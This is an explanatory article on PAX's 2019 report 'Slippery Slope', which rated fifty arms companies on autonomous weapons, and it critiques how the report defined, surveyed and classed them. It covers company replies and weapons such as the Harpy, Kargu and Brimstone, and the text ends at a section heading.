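# "Slippery Slope": PAX's 2019 rating of fifty arms companies on autonomous weapons

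## The debate over autonomous weapons in 2019 and PAX's part in it

*Slippery Slope*, by Frank Slijper, is a report from the Dutch peace organisation PAX on arms companies and autonomous weapons. It appeared in November 2019, while governments in Geneva were arguing over whether these weapons need a treaty of their own. PAX supported a treaty and had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants one. For the report, Slijper sent fifty companies a short questionnaire asking whether they were developing weapons that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and whether they had a policy to keep their work from contributing to such weapons. PAX used the answers and public information to rate each company as best practice, medium concern or high concern.

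### What counts as an autonomous weapon

PAX defined a lethal autonomous weapon to the companies as a weapon system "that can autonomously select and attack targets without meaningful human control". The popular name is "killer robot", but a drone, tank, fighter jet or ship could also have this function.

This definition depends heavily on the phrase "meaningful human control". Campaigners use the phrase to mean that a person understands the situation and really decides on the attack, a standard they want for every use of force. The phrase has no agreed legal definition, and Slijper does not supply one. Military writers use two narrower terms. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if the weapon can proceed by itself while they supervise and can stop it.

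The Harpy and the Harop, two loitering munitions made by Israel Aerospace Industries, illustrate the problem. A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. The Harpy can fly for up to nine hours, and it detects and destroys enemy radars without anyone having to approve the attack after launch. The Harop can fly for up to six hours and attack other targets too, but Slijper describes it as having a "man in the loop", and its operator can call off an attack.

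Whether the Harpy is a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what counts as meaningful human control. A commander decides when and where to launch it, knowing that it attacks radars. Some readers may accept that as meaningful control, while others may want a person to check each radar and its surroundings before the strike.

Slijper leaves such questions open and uses a looser term, "increasingly autonomous weapon", for a weapon in which more functions run without a person. He sets no threshold for it. The slippery slope of the title is the range he describes from simple automation to full autonomy, along which the human role in decisions to use force gradually shrinks. PAX does not necessarily see a problem with autonomous take-off, landing, navigation or refuelling, but it does object to weapons selecting and attacking targets autonomously.

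### Why armed forces want these weapons, and why others object

Before turning to the objections, Slijper gives several reasons for armed forces to pursue autonomy. Autonomous weapons can react faster than an enemy who waits for human decisions. Unmanned systems expose fewer troops to the fighting and can operate for long periods where an opponent makes remote control impossible.

This last advantage affects human control most directly, because a weapon that has lost contact with its operator must either hold back or attack without fresh approval. *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019) describes a 2012 US Department of Defense directive that addresses part of this problem. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that loses communications must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already chosen. For autonomous weapons more generally,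 the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate".

Russia and the United States also made a humanitarian argument at the Geneva talks. They argued that autonomous weapons could apply force more precisely and so improve compliance with the law of war, according to *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an account of the talks by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

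The legal objection starts from the same body of law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Critics doubt that a machine could do either reliably. They also argue that it might be unclear whether anyone could be held accountable for an unlawful attack. The ethical objection is that nobody should delegate a decision over life and death to an algorithm, and it would apply even if the machine had better sensors.

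Autonomous weapons also raise concerns about international security. Attacks that carry no risk for the attacker and leave no trace could lower the threshold to war. Combat between machines could escalate faster than people could intervene. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't require hard-to-obtain raw materials, so manufacturers could mass-produce them cheaply, and some would reach criminals, terrorists and warlords. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Slijper quotes, considered them potential weapons of mass destruction because a few people can launch an almost unlimited number if each weapon doesn't need its own supervisor.

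In 2019, much of the debate over autonomous weapons was about forecasts. Slijper acknowledges that some of the systems he describes had been in use for years without major legal or ethical problems. He bases his case on the direction of development and on the claim that limits are easier to set early.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. They began with informal meetings in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. The group's task was deliberately broad. It was to explore possible recommendations and agree on them. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, more than ninety countries had met eight times by September 2019 without a credible outcome.

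Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin found a consensus among states that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited. In 2019 the states also adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on their use. But the principles created no new obligations and did not settle which weapons the talks should cover. States generally agreed to concentrate on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and accepted that no clear line separates semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. They disagreed about which characteristics were key. India wanted to include the capacity to learn or to redefine a mission independently, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. At a late-night session in August, the Russian delegation insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic, since many existing weapons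 have it.

States could not agree on what to call the standard either. Most spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement", in line with its own directive. At US insistence, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its final report for 2019. This made companies harder to rate, because PAX had no legal definition to hold them to, and two companies that both promised human control could mean quite different things by it.

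Slijper counted 29 states in favour of a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2019), dated 25 October, already listed thirty. One of Slijper's 29, China, wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production, as Slijper mentions in an endnote.

France and Germany proposed a political declaration without legal force, while Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States held that existing law was enough. Ten European governments, including the Dutch, agreed that human control over the use of force was important, but Human Rights Watch (2019) noted in November that none was working for new international law. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block what a majority wants (Human Rights Watch, 2020). In August 2019 Russia and the United States again called treaty negotiations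 "premature". The annual meeting in November gave the experts ten more days of talks for 2020 and a slightly wider task, but did not open negotiations.

### From states to companies

PAX, based in Utrecht, says its purpose is to protect civilians against acts of war, end armed violence and build peace. The coalition it co-founded with Human Rights Watch and other organisations in 2013 had 129 member organisations in 60 countries by late October 2019.

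The company ratings came from a PAX research project called Reprogramming War. PAX planned four reports, each on a group that might help develop lethal autonomous weapons: states, technology companies, arms companies, and universities. Slijper and colleagues published the first in April 2019, covering the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. They stated the project's aim as "dissuading the private sector from contributing" to these weapons. The report on technology companies followed in August and the one on arms companies in November. Beck, Beenes and Kayser (2020) completed the series the following February with *Conflicted intelligence*, on universities.

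PAX still held that states should lead by agreeing on a ban. It also approached companies because states mostly commission others to develop their weapons. In the past this meant the arms industry, but Slijper and colleagues argue that digital technology has drawn in technology companies and university departments, which have much of the expertise that armed forces now want. A company can also adopt a policy without waiting for a consensus in Geneva. Slijper said in C4ISRNET's *We are on the verge of a no-win AI arms race*, a trade-press article on the first report, that "in the meantime" companies and research institutes had "a major responsibility". PAX also hoped that each company that spoke out would strengthen the norm that people must control the selection and attack of targets.

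Two episodes in 2018 gave some support to this hope. The South Korean technical university KAIST had started work with the arms producer Hanwha Systems on artificial intelligence for weapons. Scientists called for a boycott, and KAIST gave public assurances that it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons. At Google, employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to interpret video images, and the company did not renew its contract. Both institutions depend on their public reputation and on researchers who can work elsewhere. It is less clear that the same pressure would sway an arms company whose main customers are defence ministries.

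### The survey of technology companies

PAX's *Don't be evil?*, the second report in the series, took its title from a former motto of Google. It covered fifty companies from twelve countries, with products ranging from computer hardware and pattern-recognition software to drones and ground robots. PAX asked each company about its current activities and its policies, and combined the replies with its own research. In PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, a statement on the results, the organisation gave three criteria for the rating:

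- whether the company develops technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons;
- whether it works on relevant military projects;
- whether it has committed itself to not contributing to such weapons.

PAX rated a company "high concern" if it met the first two criteria and had made no commitment to keep its technology out of these weapons. A "best practice" rating required a clear commitment to do so. PAX rated seven companies best practice, 22 medium concern and 21 high concern.

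Google was among the seven. Its 2018 AI principles included a promise not to design or deploy artificial intelligence for weapons, a policy it has since changed. Google told PAX that it had reviewed more than a hundred projects, products and deals since announcing the principles. VisionLabs, a Russian maker of recognition software, replied that its contracts prohibit military use. PAX relied here on the companies' own statements, but a denial alone did not earn the top rating. PAX announced in a headline that IBM was not building lethal autonomous weapons, yet *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2019) lists IBM under medium concern, together with Apple and Facebook.

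PAX put Amazon and Microsoft in the "high concern" class because they combined relevant technology and military work with no stated limit. According to *Don't Be Evil*, a Clingendael Spectator article presenting PAX's case, both companies worked on recognition software, drones and cloud infrastructure, and both were bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth 10 billion dollars. Microsoft also had a 480-million-dollar contract to supply the US military with augmented-reality headsets for training and combat. Neither contract was for an autonomous weapon.

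AerialX, a small Canadian company with a much more direct connection to autonomous weapons, was also rated "high concern". Its DroneBullet is a miniature kamikaze drone that can identify, track and strike other drones from an approved set of targets without further human help, and the company was working on a version with a warhead. The rating alone did not distinguish a bidder for a cloud contract from the maker of a self-guiding interceptor.

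Press coverage did little to preserve the difference. An Agence France-Presse story, which the South China Morning Post ran as *US tech giants 'putting world at risk of killer AI', study finds*, opened by saying that Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were putting the world at risk "through killer robot development". PAX had used almost the same words, but said only that the companies might be doing so.

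Three months later, PAX applied this model to the arms industry, again rating fifty companies in three classes. It kept the first and third criteria almost unchanged. The second criterion was now whether a company worked on increasingly autonomous weapons, since involvement in military projects would hardly have distinguished one arms producer from another.

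## How PAX chose, questioned and classed fifty arms companies

Slijper selected companies for their size, their relevance to autonomous weapons, or both. He began with the twelve companies that both SIPRI and the trade publication Defense News ranked among the twenty largest arms producers. These included Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems, Airbus and the Russian air-defence producer Almaz-Antey. He then added companies lower on the two top-100 lists that were active in unmanned systems and increasingly autonomous weapons. The rest of the fifty, about a dozen, were small specialists from outside the lists.

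Sixteen of the fifty companies are American, fifteen are European and three are Russian. China and Israel have four each, South Korea has three and Australia has two. Singapore, Taiwan and Turkey have one each.

No Chinese company could qualify by size alone. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2017* (Fleurant, Kuimova and colleagues, 2018) left out Chinese companies for lack of reliable sales figures, but estimated that AVIC, NORINCO and CETC would have made the top ten. Defense News' *Chinese firms bump down Western companies on Top 100 list* (2019) used estimates from a London research institute that put seven Chinese companies in the top twenty. Three of the seven, AVIC, NORINCO and CASC, are among PAX's fifty. CETC is not, even though Slijper describes a swarm of 119 drones it launched in 2017.

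PAX picked many of the companies for their work on unmanned or autonomous systems, so the results cannot be projected onto the arms industry as a whole. It classed thirty of the fifty (60 per cent) as high concern, but a random sample of arms producers would include many makers of ammunition, engines or uniforms, and probably far fewer high-concern companies.

Corporate structure also affected the ratings. PAX did not rate the European missile producer MBDA separately, although it ranks 26th on SIPRI's list. The Brimstone missile, which MBDA makes, appears in PAX's table under MBDA's three owners, Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo. For Volvo, PAX relied on a reply from Arquus, a French subsidiary that makes armoured vehicles. The reply described only Arquus's own policy and its understanding of French policy.

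### The two questions

PAX gave the companies its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon and asked two questions. The first was whether the company was currently researching, developing or producing such weapons "or key components thereof", and companies could answer yes, no or "prefer not to answer". The second was whether the company had a position or policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to developing these weapons. PAX asked companies with a policy to share it, and the others to explain why they had none.

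The definition did not specify what counted as "meaningful human control", so the maker of a weapon like the Harpy could answer "no" to the first question in good faith. The second question gave PAX more information because a company had to explain its position in its own words.

Neither question covered details of particular weapons, such as which functions run without a person or whether an operator can call off an attack. Slijper used company websites and military trade media for such details. He also asked Milrem, an Estonian maker of unmanned ground vehicles, further questions about how its policy applied to its vehicles and to the companies it works with. His endnotes cite two emails from Milrem and one from each of the nine other companies whose replies he quotes.

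PAX did not ask the companies for the names of weapons, and most of them sent it nothing. At least one journalist misunderstood this division between survey and research. Benson, in *We're running out of time to stop killer robots*, an article for the website Inverse, found it notable "how much detail these companies were willing to give PAX", including the names of weapons, and took this as a sign that they did not fear being held accountable.

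### The rules for the three classes

PAX's three criteria were relevant technology, work on increasingly autonomous weapons, and a commitment not to contribute to lethal autonomous ones. Slijper does not score or weight these criteria. The key to his table of companies instead defines each class by a combination of what a company works on and how it responded:

| | Explained how it ensures human control | Gave no meaningful response |
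|---|---|---|
| **Works on relevant autonomous weapons technology** | Best practice or medium concern | High concern |
| **Not known to work on such technology** | Best practice | Medium concern |

Four companies came out as best practice, 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. The four were Leonardo, Milrem, the British company QinetiQ, and Volvo for Arquus. In the text, Slijper singles out ten of the high-concern companies:

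- Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon from the United States;
- AVIC and CASC from China;
- Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), Elbit and Rafael from Israel;
- Rostec from Russia;
- STM from Turkey.

He describes all ten as working on the "most relevant" technologies without clear policies on how they ensure meaningful human control.

The executive summary words the rules slightly differently. It requires a best-practice company to have responded with "a clearly framed position or policy" for keeping a human in the loop. A high-concern company works on increasingly autonomous weapons, did not respond in a meaningful way and does "not appear to have a policy in place". The key to the table omits this last condition, so a company that had published a good policy but ignored PAX's email would be of high concern under the key but not under the summary.

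### How silence affected the ratings

Eleven of the fifty companies replied, and eight of those answered the questions. Elbit and IAI replied without answering them, and Slijper does not identify the third company that did so. Northrop Grumman was the only one of the sixteen American companies to reply, whereas at least six of the fifteen European companies did. The replies that Slijper cites date from 13 September to 14 October 2019.

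If PAX already knew that a company was working on relevant technology, it used the company's response to decide whether to class it as high concern. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are among the world's five largest arms producers, and both develop unmanned systems. Northrop Grumman told PAX that it was not developing lethal autonomous weapons but had no policy specifically covering the area. Lockheed Martin did not reply, and PAX classed it as high concern.

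Northrop Grumman was probably of medium concern. Slijper does not give its class in the text, but he groups it with BAE Systems, Thales and Singapore's ST Engineering as companies with a "less clear position" whose replies were still a positive development. Medium concern is the likely class for all of them, since they answered and he names only four companies as best practice. If so, at least 27 of the 30 high-concern companies never replied to PAX.

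Quartz's *With no laws to stop them, defense firms are on track to...*, published when the report came out, described the thirty as manufacturers "that don't have policies against developing these kinds of weapons systems". PAX had shown only that it had not found clear policies at these companies, most of which had not told it whether they had one.

Some of them may never have seen the questions. Slijper writes in an annex that PAX put both questions to every company in the table. But according to one of his endnotes, emails to four of the largest Chinese producers, CASIC, CASC, CSIC and NORINCO, bounced. Of the four, only CASIC had a contact form on its website. CASC and NORINCO are still in the table, and PAX classed CASC as high concern. AVIC and Yunzhou, a Chinese maker of unmanned boats, had working addresses but did not reply.

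PAX had some grounds for its view of CASC, which makes loitering munitions and had no clear public policy on human control. Outsiders had no more assurance about its weapons than about those of a company that had ignored the email. But "did not respond" suggests that CASC chose not to answer, and there is no evidence that it made that choice. PAX could have marked in the table which companies it failed to reach, instead of leaving this to an endnote.

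Slijper acknowledges that Chinese companies are particularly difficult to assess, and to some extent Russian and South Korean ones too. Meia Nouwens, who helped estimate the Chinese revenues for Defense News, had similar trouble. She said that figures for 2018 had been much harder to gather than those for previous years, and that one company had blocked access to its website from outside China.

However, secrecy does not always count against a company. PAX lists Raytheon's Patriot air-defence system among its examples of autonomous systems. For Almaz-Antey, maker of the Russian S-400 air-defence system, it lists none and marks the entry as unknown. Under the key, a company that reveals neither its weapons nor its policy is only of medium concern, while one that advertises its weapons but says nothing about its policy is of high concern.

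PAX had treated failure to answer differently in its survey of technology companies three months earlier. The high-concern rule in PAX's *Google and IBM aren’t building lethal Autonomous Weapons* depended on the lack of a commitment and did not mention whether a company had answered the survey. Klare describes the medium class in that survey as including companies with military work that had refused to answer. The counts of high-concern companies in the two industries, 21 in August and 30 in November, are therefore not directly comparable.

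### Overlapping classes

A company that works on relevant technology and explains how it ensures human control fits the key's definitions of both best practice and medium concern. QinetiQ is one such company. PAX lists the Titan, a ground robot that can carry weapons, among QinetiQ's systems but still rated the company best practice. Slijper accepts this result and notes that some of the four best-practice companies may produce weapons "with certain levels of autonomy".

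Slijper seems to have separated the two classes by how clearly each company stated its position. He writes that the four best-practice companies had "clearly set out" how they keep their technology out of lethal autonomous weapons, and he found the other four answers less clear. The distinction is reasonable, but he gives no test for it, so another researcher with the same eight replies might have classed some companies differently.

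The medium class is also hard to reconstruct. If four of its 16 members were the companies with less clear answers, then under the key the other 12 could only be there because PAX did not know them to be working on relevant autonomous weapons technology. Yet the table lists at least one example of an "autonomous system" for every company except Almaz-Antey, and so for at least 11 of those 12.

PAX may have counted only systems that came closer to selecting and attacking targets. Some of the listed systems are not weapons, such as the underwater vehicles of the American company Teledyne, and PAX does not necessarily object to autonomous navigation. But Slijper does not explain which systems counted, so readers cannot check why a particular company was not placed in the worst class.

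As a result, "medium concern" can describe a company that is building an advanced combat drone and gave PAX a partial account of its policy, or one that has no known work on autonomous weapons and ignored the survey. The rating doesn't mean that a company's weapons are halfway between remotely controlled and fully autonomous.

### What PAX said about the limits of its method

Slijper acknowledges several of these limits. He used only public information and did not intend to give an exhaustive overview of the companies or their technology. Because many technical details are secret, he draws no conclusions from "the perceived levels of autonomy and human control" in the products he describes. According to a note under the table, the ratings do not cover other controversial weapons or the countries to which a company exports.

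He also warns against taking product descriptions at face value. For years, arms producers used "autonomous" as a selling point, sometimes for weapons that were merely automated. Once the public debate began, many started to mention a "human in the loop" instead. The new wording may reflect a change in the weapons or only in their marketing.

These caveats are hard to reconcile with the second criterion. To decide whether a company worked on "increasingly autonomous weapons", PAX had to judge how autonomous the company's products were. The ratings needed only a rough judgement, but PAX based it on the same brochures and trade articles that Slijper tells readers to treat with care.

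In its press release, PAX said that it rated the companies "according to their commitment to not develop lethal autonomous weapon systems", which is a fair summary of the method. In the same release, Slijper said that some companies were developing the technology "with no clear human in the loop", a claim about weapons rather than commitments. PAX was more careful in an opinion article that week, Global Issues' *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (2019), where it wrote that human operators still partly controlled existing systems.

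### The case for rating companies on their answers

PAX had no practical way to rate the weapons themselves, because whether a missile chooses its own target can depend on software that outsiders are not allowed to inspect. Slijper cites an anti-ship missile developed by Lockheed Martin and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Both declined to tell the New York Times how it decides on targets. Policies are easier to compare, and a company can disclose one without revealing a military secret.

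Companies could also get out of the worst class easily, by explaining in an email how they ensure human control. They did not have to cancel a weapon or open their laboratories. PAX would then publish what they wrote, so journalists, investors and employees could later hold them to it. Polite refusals from Elbit and IAI were not enough to get them out of the worst class.

This incentive is flawed because a company can improve its rating without changing its products. PAX recommended measures that would make a policy harder to ignore, such as an ethics committee to assess each new project and contract clauses against using the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. It did not require these measures for a best-practice rating, and it could not check whether the companies followed the policies they described.

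Arms producers may also not mind a bad rating much. Quartz noted that companies such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon do almost all their business with armed forces and have little to fear from consumers. Sales figures largely support this. According to Fleurant and colleagues, arms made up 88 per cent of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2017 and 94 per cent of Raytheon's. The share was only 29 per cent for Boeing, which also sells airliners, but Boeing did not reply to PAX either.

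## What the companies answered and which weapons worried PAX

PAX wanted companies to commit themselves early because it saw few technical obstacles left to lethal autonomous weapons. In its view, manufacturers add autonomy one function at a time, first for take-off and navigation, then for finding targets, then for identifying them. Each addition is useful in its own right, but in the end a person only has to approve an attack that the machine has already prepared. Slijper argues that going from identifying targets without a human decision to destroying them is "a small step that could be achieved with existing technology".

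Taranis is an experimental stealth drone developed by a team led by BAE Systems. Its designers wanted it to fly to a preselected area, identify a threat and send the data to an operator, who would check the target and approve the attack. The step to an autonomous attack could be small, because removing the operator's approval could leave the rest of the sequence unchanged. The Times reported in 2016 that BAE was working on the assumption that it might one day have to offer autonomous strikes.

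Unreliable communications give armed forces a reason to take this step, and swarms could give them another. Slijper describes OFFSET, a US research programme that aimed to use 250 or more drones and ground robots together in cities. A small crew could hardly check every target for a swarm that size.

But customers can also demand more human control. The South Korean company DoDAAM, one of PAX's fifty, originally designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DoDAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give a manual command before the gun can fire, and said that all its customers used this mode. SIPRI also found that Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had each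 cancelled loitering munitions that could attack autonomously, partly because autonomous targeting was controversial.

These cases are evidence against an automatic slide towards full autonomy, but are compatible with Slijper's narrower claim about the technology. DoDAAM kept a fully autonomous mode in the turret, so a customer could remove the human decision by changing a setting.

### Loose use of "autonomous"

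Slijper's warning about manufacturers' marketing language applies to several of the fifty companies. Northrop Grumman seemed to him to call everything unmanned "autonomous". Lockheed Martin used the word for its LRASM anti-ship missile until 2014, the year the Geneva talks began, while the Pentagon said the missile was only semi-autonomous. The Polish company WB Group advertised its Warmate loitering munition as a "fully autonomous solution" and said in the same description that the operator "has full control".

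Some of the confusion over the word "autonomous" predates the debate about autonomous weapons. SIPRI notes that missile engineers call a missile autonomous if it can find its preassigned target by itself, whereas diplomats are mainly concerned with machines that choose the target. Asking whether a particular weapon is autonomous is less useful than asking who or what picks its target and whether a person can still stop the attack after launch.

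### The Harpy family and the Kargu

Loitering munitions worried PAX most. Slijper describes them and other aerial weapons as "just one step away from operating without meaningful human control".

IAI's original Harpy, which needs no approval for an attack after launch, had arguably taken that step long before 2019. The newer models are harder to classify. SIPRI found that the Harop has a fully autonomous mode as well as the "man in the loop" mode that Slijper mentions, and so does a later version of the Harpy. Operators seemed to use the autonomous mode only against air defences. For other targets, such as armoured vehicles, a person supervises through the munition's cameras and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a human in the loop in April 2016, when it used Harops to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

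In February 2019 IAI unveiled the Mini Harpy, which has a range of 100 kilometres and can fly for two hours. The company promised operators control up to the last moment, including "cessation of attack at any stage", but also advertised that the weapon waits for a target to appear and destroys it "within seconds". Both statements can be true, but an operator with only seconds to judge a target may do little more than let the attack go ahead. Slijper reports both in the body of *Slippery Slope*, but only the second in its executive summary. PAX's press release said the Mini Harpy could "independently detect, attack and destroy enemy targets" and did not mention the operator.

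The Kargu, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a much smaller weapon. It weighs less than seven kilograms, flies for up to half an hour and has a range of 15 kilometres. STM had delivered about 150 to the Turkish armed forces, and its general manager suggested they would go to eastern Turkey and the Syrian border. He also said up to thirty could operate as a swarm.

In a promotional video, STM claimed that the Kargu could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". Taken literally, this means a person chooses a place and the drone flies there by itself, which many older missiles can do. PAX worried more about STM's work on artificial intelligence, including facial recognition, which might let the drone pick out a person. New Scientist concluded that Turkey would be the first country to use drones that could find, track and kill people without human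 intervention.

Slijper writes that STM "has been working on" facial recognition. According to the opinion article PAX published in Global Issues the same week, the Kargu could already use it to select targets. Slijper cites no test of this function and doesn't establish whether an operator would have to confirm the target. The evidence for autonomous target selection was therefore much weaker for the Kargu than for the Harpy.

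### Brimstone and THeMIS

The dual-mode Brimstone is a missile for attacking armoured vehicles, made by the British arm of MBDA. Most guided missiles home in on a target that a person has picked. SIPRI listed Brimstone as one of the few that have some autonomy in selecting targets, and the only one of those in service in 2017.

In the missile's radar mode, the operator gives it an area to search and a type of target to look for. The operator must first assess whether friendly forces or civilians are at risk there. After launch, the missile scans the area and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Several missiles fired together can coordinate so that they don't all hit the same vehicle. Think Defence quotes the Royal Air Force (RAF) as distinguishing an indirect mode, for targets out of sight of the attacking aircraft, from a direct mode, in which the pilot selects the target.

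Slijper quotes SIPRI's finding that Brimstone operates "in full autonomy" once launched and has no human-in-the-loop mode. He leaves out the next sentence, where SIPRI adds that an operator can instead guide the missile with a laser. The omission matters because the RAF relied on the laser over Syria and Iraq. According to UST Media, the RAF's rules of engagement required crews to identify the target visually and lock on before launch, which kept an operator in control from target selection to impact. Brimstone's designers had planned for a Cold War battlefield, where they could rely on a missile fired towards the enemy to find hostile tanks.

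Milrem's THeMIS, a tracked ground vehicle from Estonia, was much less autonomous than the other three weapons. Two soldiers had to operate it, within sight and from no more than 100 metres away. Slijper calls it "far from being a lethal autonomous weapon". He includes it because large arms producers had adopted it as a test platform for their weapons, and because Milrem wanted to make it navigate more independently.

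Milrem told PAX that the vehicle's autonomy was only for movement. THeMIS could drive between waypoints and avoid obstacles, but it was "simply not possible to autonomously target". However, *Dirty Profits 7*, a May 2019 report by the German organisation Facing Finance on arms companies and the banks that finance them, cites earlier indications from Milrem that THeMIS had the components to identify likely combatants and target them on its own. Both accounts may be true, since THeMIS could have had the components without a working targeting function.

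The maker of a vehicle also doesn't control everything a weapon mounted on it can do. In 2019 MBDA presented a plan to mount six Brimstone missiles on a THeMIS. Even if the missiles searched for tanks by themselves, Milrem could truthfully say that its vehicle did not select targets. When Slijper asked about its partners, Milrem replied that it always chose companies with the same values, and that this ensured the final product followed those values too.

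### The companies' answers

QinetiQ described the most formal policy of the ten companies that Slijper quotes. Its ethics committee had drawn up group-wide rules on unmanned systems, and its main board had approved them. The rules prohibit developing "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". Because they cover any system with that capability, a turret like the Super aEgis II would break them even if every customer left the autonomous mode switched off. QinetiQ added that only trained military personnel could decide on targets and fire from its armed Titan robot.

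Arquus, answering for Volvo, adopted PAX's standard. It wrote that a weapon should be "at all times under meaningful human control" and should never open fire autonomously. Milrem said that people should always keep control over all defence systems, including weapons.

Leonardo's standard was looser than QinetiQ's. The company denied researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or their key components, and it wanted "supervision and human control" in safety-critical uses. But it accepted a human on the loop as well as in the loop, whereas QinetiQ's wording appears to rule out supervision alone. Leonardo also promised to distinguish between civilian and military targets and to respect proportionality, both of which the law already requires. PAX still rated Leonardo best practice, like the other three.

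BAE Systems also denied working on lethal autonomous weapons, but it was vaguer about its policy. It supported its customers' view "that there needs to be human input over the use of force". Slijper reasonably reads "input" as a more distant and limited role than "control", since an officer who programs a search area hours before an attack has given input but may not control the attack itself. BAE also presented the principle as its customers' view, so it is unclear what the company would do if a customer changed its mind.

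BAE had been firmer in 2018, when it wrote to Facing Finance that there should "always be a 'human in the loop'" for key decisions, including the use of lethal force. *Dirty Profits 7* quotes the correspondence. BAE's chairman, Roger Carr, had called autonomous weapons "very dangerous" and "fundamentally wrong". The reply to PAX didn't repeat the 2018 commitment, although BAE could easily have done so. This doesn't prove that BAE had abandoned its position, since different staff may have written the two letters.

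Thales's written reply to PAX was more general than its chief executive's statements to journalists. Patrice Caine told them in January 2019 that it was "not that difficult to say no to killer robots". At the same event, he announced that Thales would write its own rules for artificial intelligence in situations where lives are at stake, because legislation was too slow, as Computable (2019) reported. The reply to PAX referred to an initiative for transparent, understandable and ethical artificial intelligence "where humans always remain in control", and to an ethics charter that Thales was still preparing. Slijper lists Thales among the companies that denied working on lethal autonomous weapons, but the passage he quotes doesn't mention weapons.

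In a statement published by Human Rights Watch, Tony Fortin of the Observatoire des armements had already accused France's armed forces ministry of ruling out killer robots while developing weapons under less and less human control. He gave the example of Man Machine Teaming, a programme of Dassault and Thales.

Northrop Grumman denied developing autonomous weapons but had no specific policy on them, and referred PAX to its general human rights policy. ST Engineering also denied working on these weapons and said it complied with Singapore's laws, UN sanctions and all treaty obligations. This assurance added little on autonomy, because no treaty specifically banned autonomous weapons.

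The two Israeli companies that replied gave no position. IAI wrote that "at this point" it would not take part, and Elbit wrote that it could not go beyond its published information. That information described Elbit's SkyStriker loitering munition as "fully autonomous" but also as striking "operator-designated targets". PAX could have asked Elbit whether operators designate the targets for all its weapons or only for this one.

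The clearest call for a ban came from outside the fifty companies. In a position paper in early 2019, the BDI, the main association of German industry, insisted that a machine must not make the final decision to use a weapon against humans. It asked the German government to work for a binding ban, although Germany was then proposing only a political declaration in Geneva. In its programme for an event at the Munich Security Conference, the BDI (2019) also saw "weighty ethical reasons" against partly and especially fully autonomous weapons, but predicted that artificial intelligence would become decisive in military conflicts.

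A ban would also bind competitors, so an industry may find it easier to support than a promise by one company. However, the BDI's wording was narrower than PAX's because it covered only weapons used "against humans". A manufacturer could argue that this excludes the Harpy, which attacks radars, and Brimstone, which attacks tanks, even though radars and tanks usually have people in or near them. PAX recorded no answer from Rheinmetall, the largest German arms producer.

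### One missile with three owners

Airbus and BAE Systems each own 37.5 per cent of MBDA, and Leonardo owns the remaining 25 per cent. PAX listed MBDA's Brimstone missile under all three companies. It rated Leonardo best practice, received a vaguer answer from BAE and recorded no answer from Airbus. These differences cannot reflect how the missile selects targets, since it is the same missile in each case.

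Leonardo's answer does not settle that question either. If an operator guides Brimstone with a laser, the missile meets Leonardo's standard of supervision and human control. In radar mode, a person chooses the area, the type of target and the moment of launch, but cannot supervise the search that follows. Leonardo could still deny in good faith that the missile is a lethal autonomous weapon if it regards those choices as meaningful control. Some official definitions would support that position. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British parliament, the US Department of Defense counts homing munitions used against prespecified categories of target as semi-autonomous.

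Even QinetiQ's stricter wording might not exclude Brimstone. QinetiQ prohibits systems that can fire without human intervention, but a person fires Brimstone before the missile selects its target. A person also launches the Harpy before it selects a target, so a company could promise never to let a machine open fire and still sell weapons that select their targets.

A manufacturer's policy also doesn't determine how its customers use a weapon. The RAF's rules of engagement kept Brimstone in laser mode over Syria and Iraq, but those rules did not bind other buyers. *Dirty Profits 7* lists 1,000 Brimstones among exports to the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, and the British Foreign Office admitted in 2016 that Saudi forces had used the missile there. Which mode they used is not public, and none of the three owners' policies would show it.

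The best defence of PAX is that a policy is a commitment about future decisions, not a description of existing products. If MBDA proposed a Brimstone without laser guidance, Leonardo's managers and employees could object that it broke the company's stated standard. Critics can also cite that standard when they question the missile's radar mode. Airbus gave PAX no standard that critics could use this way, so on this view Leonardo deserved a better rating.

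This defence works only if somebody compares the policy with the products. Slijper asked Milrem how its position applied to THeMIS, the least autonomous of the four weapons, but he cites no similar follow-up with Leonardo. PAX could have asked whether Brimstone's radar mode met Leonardo's standard before rating the company best practice.

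## How the report was used, and what happened up to 2026

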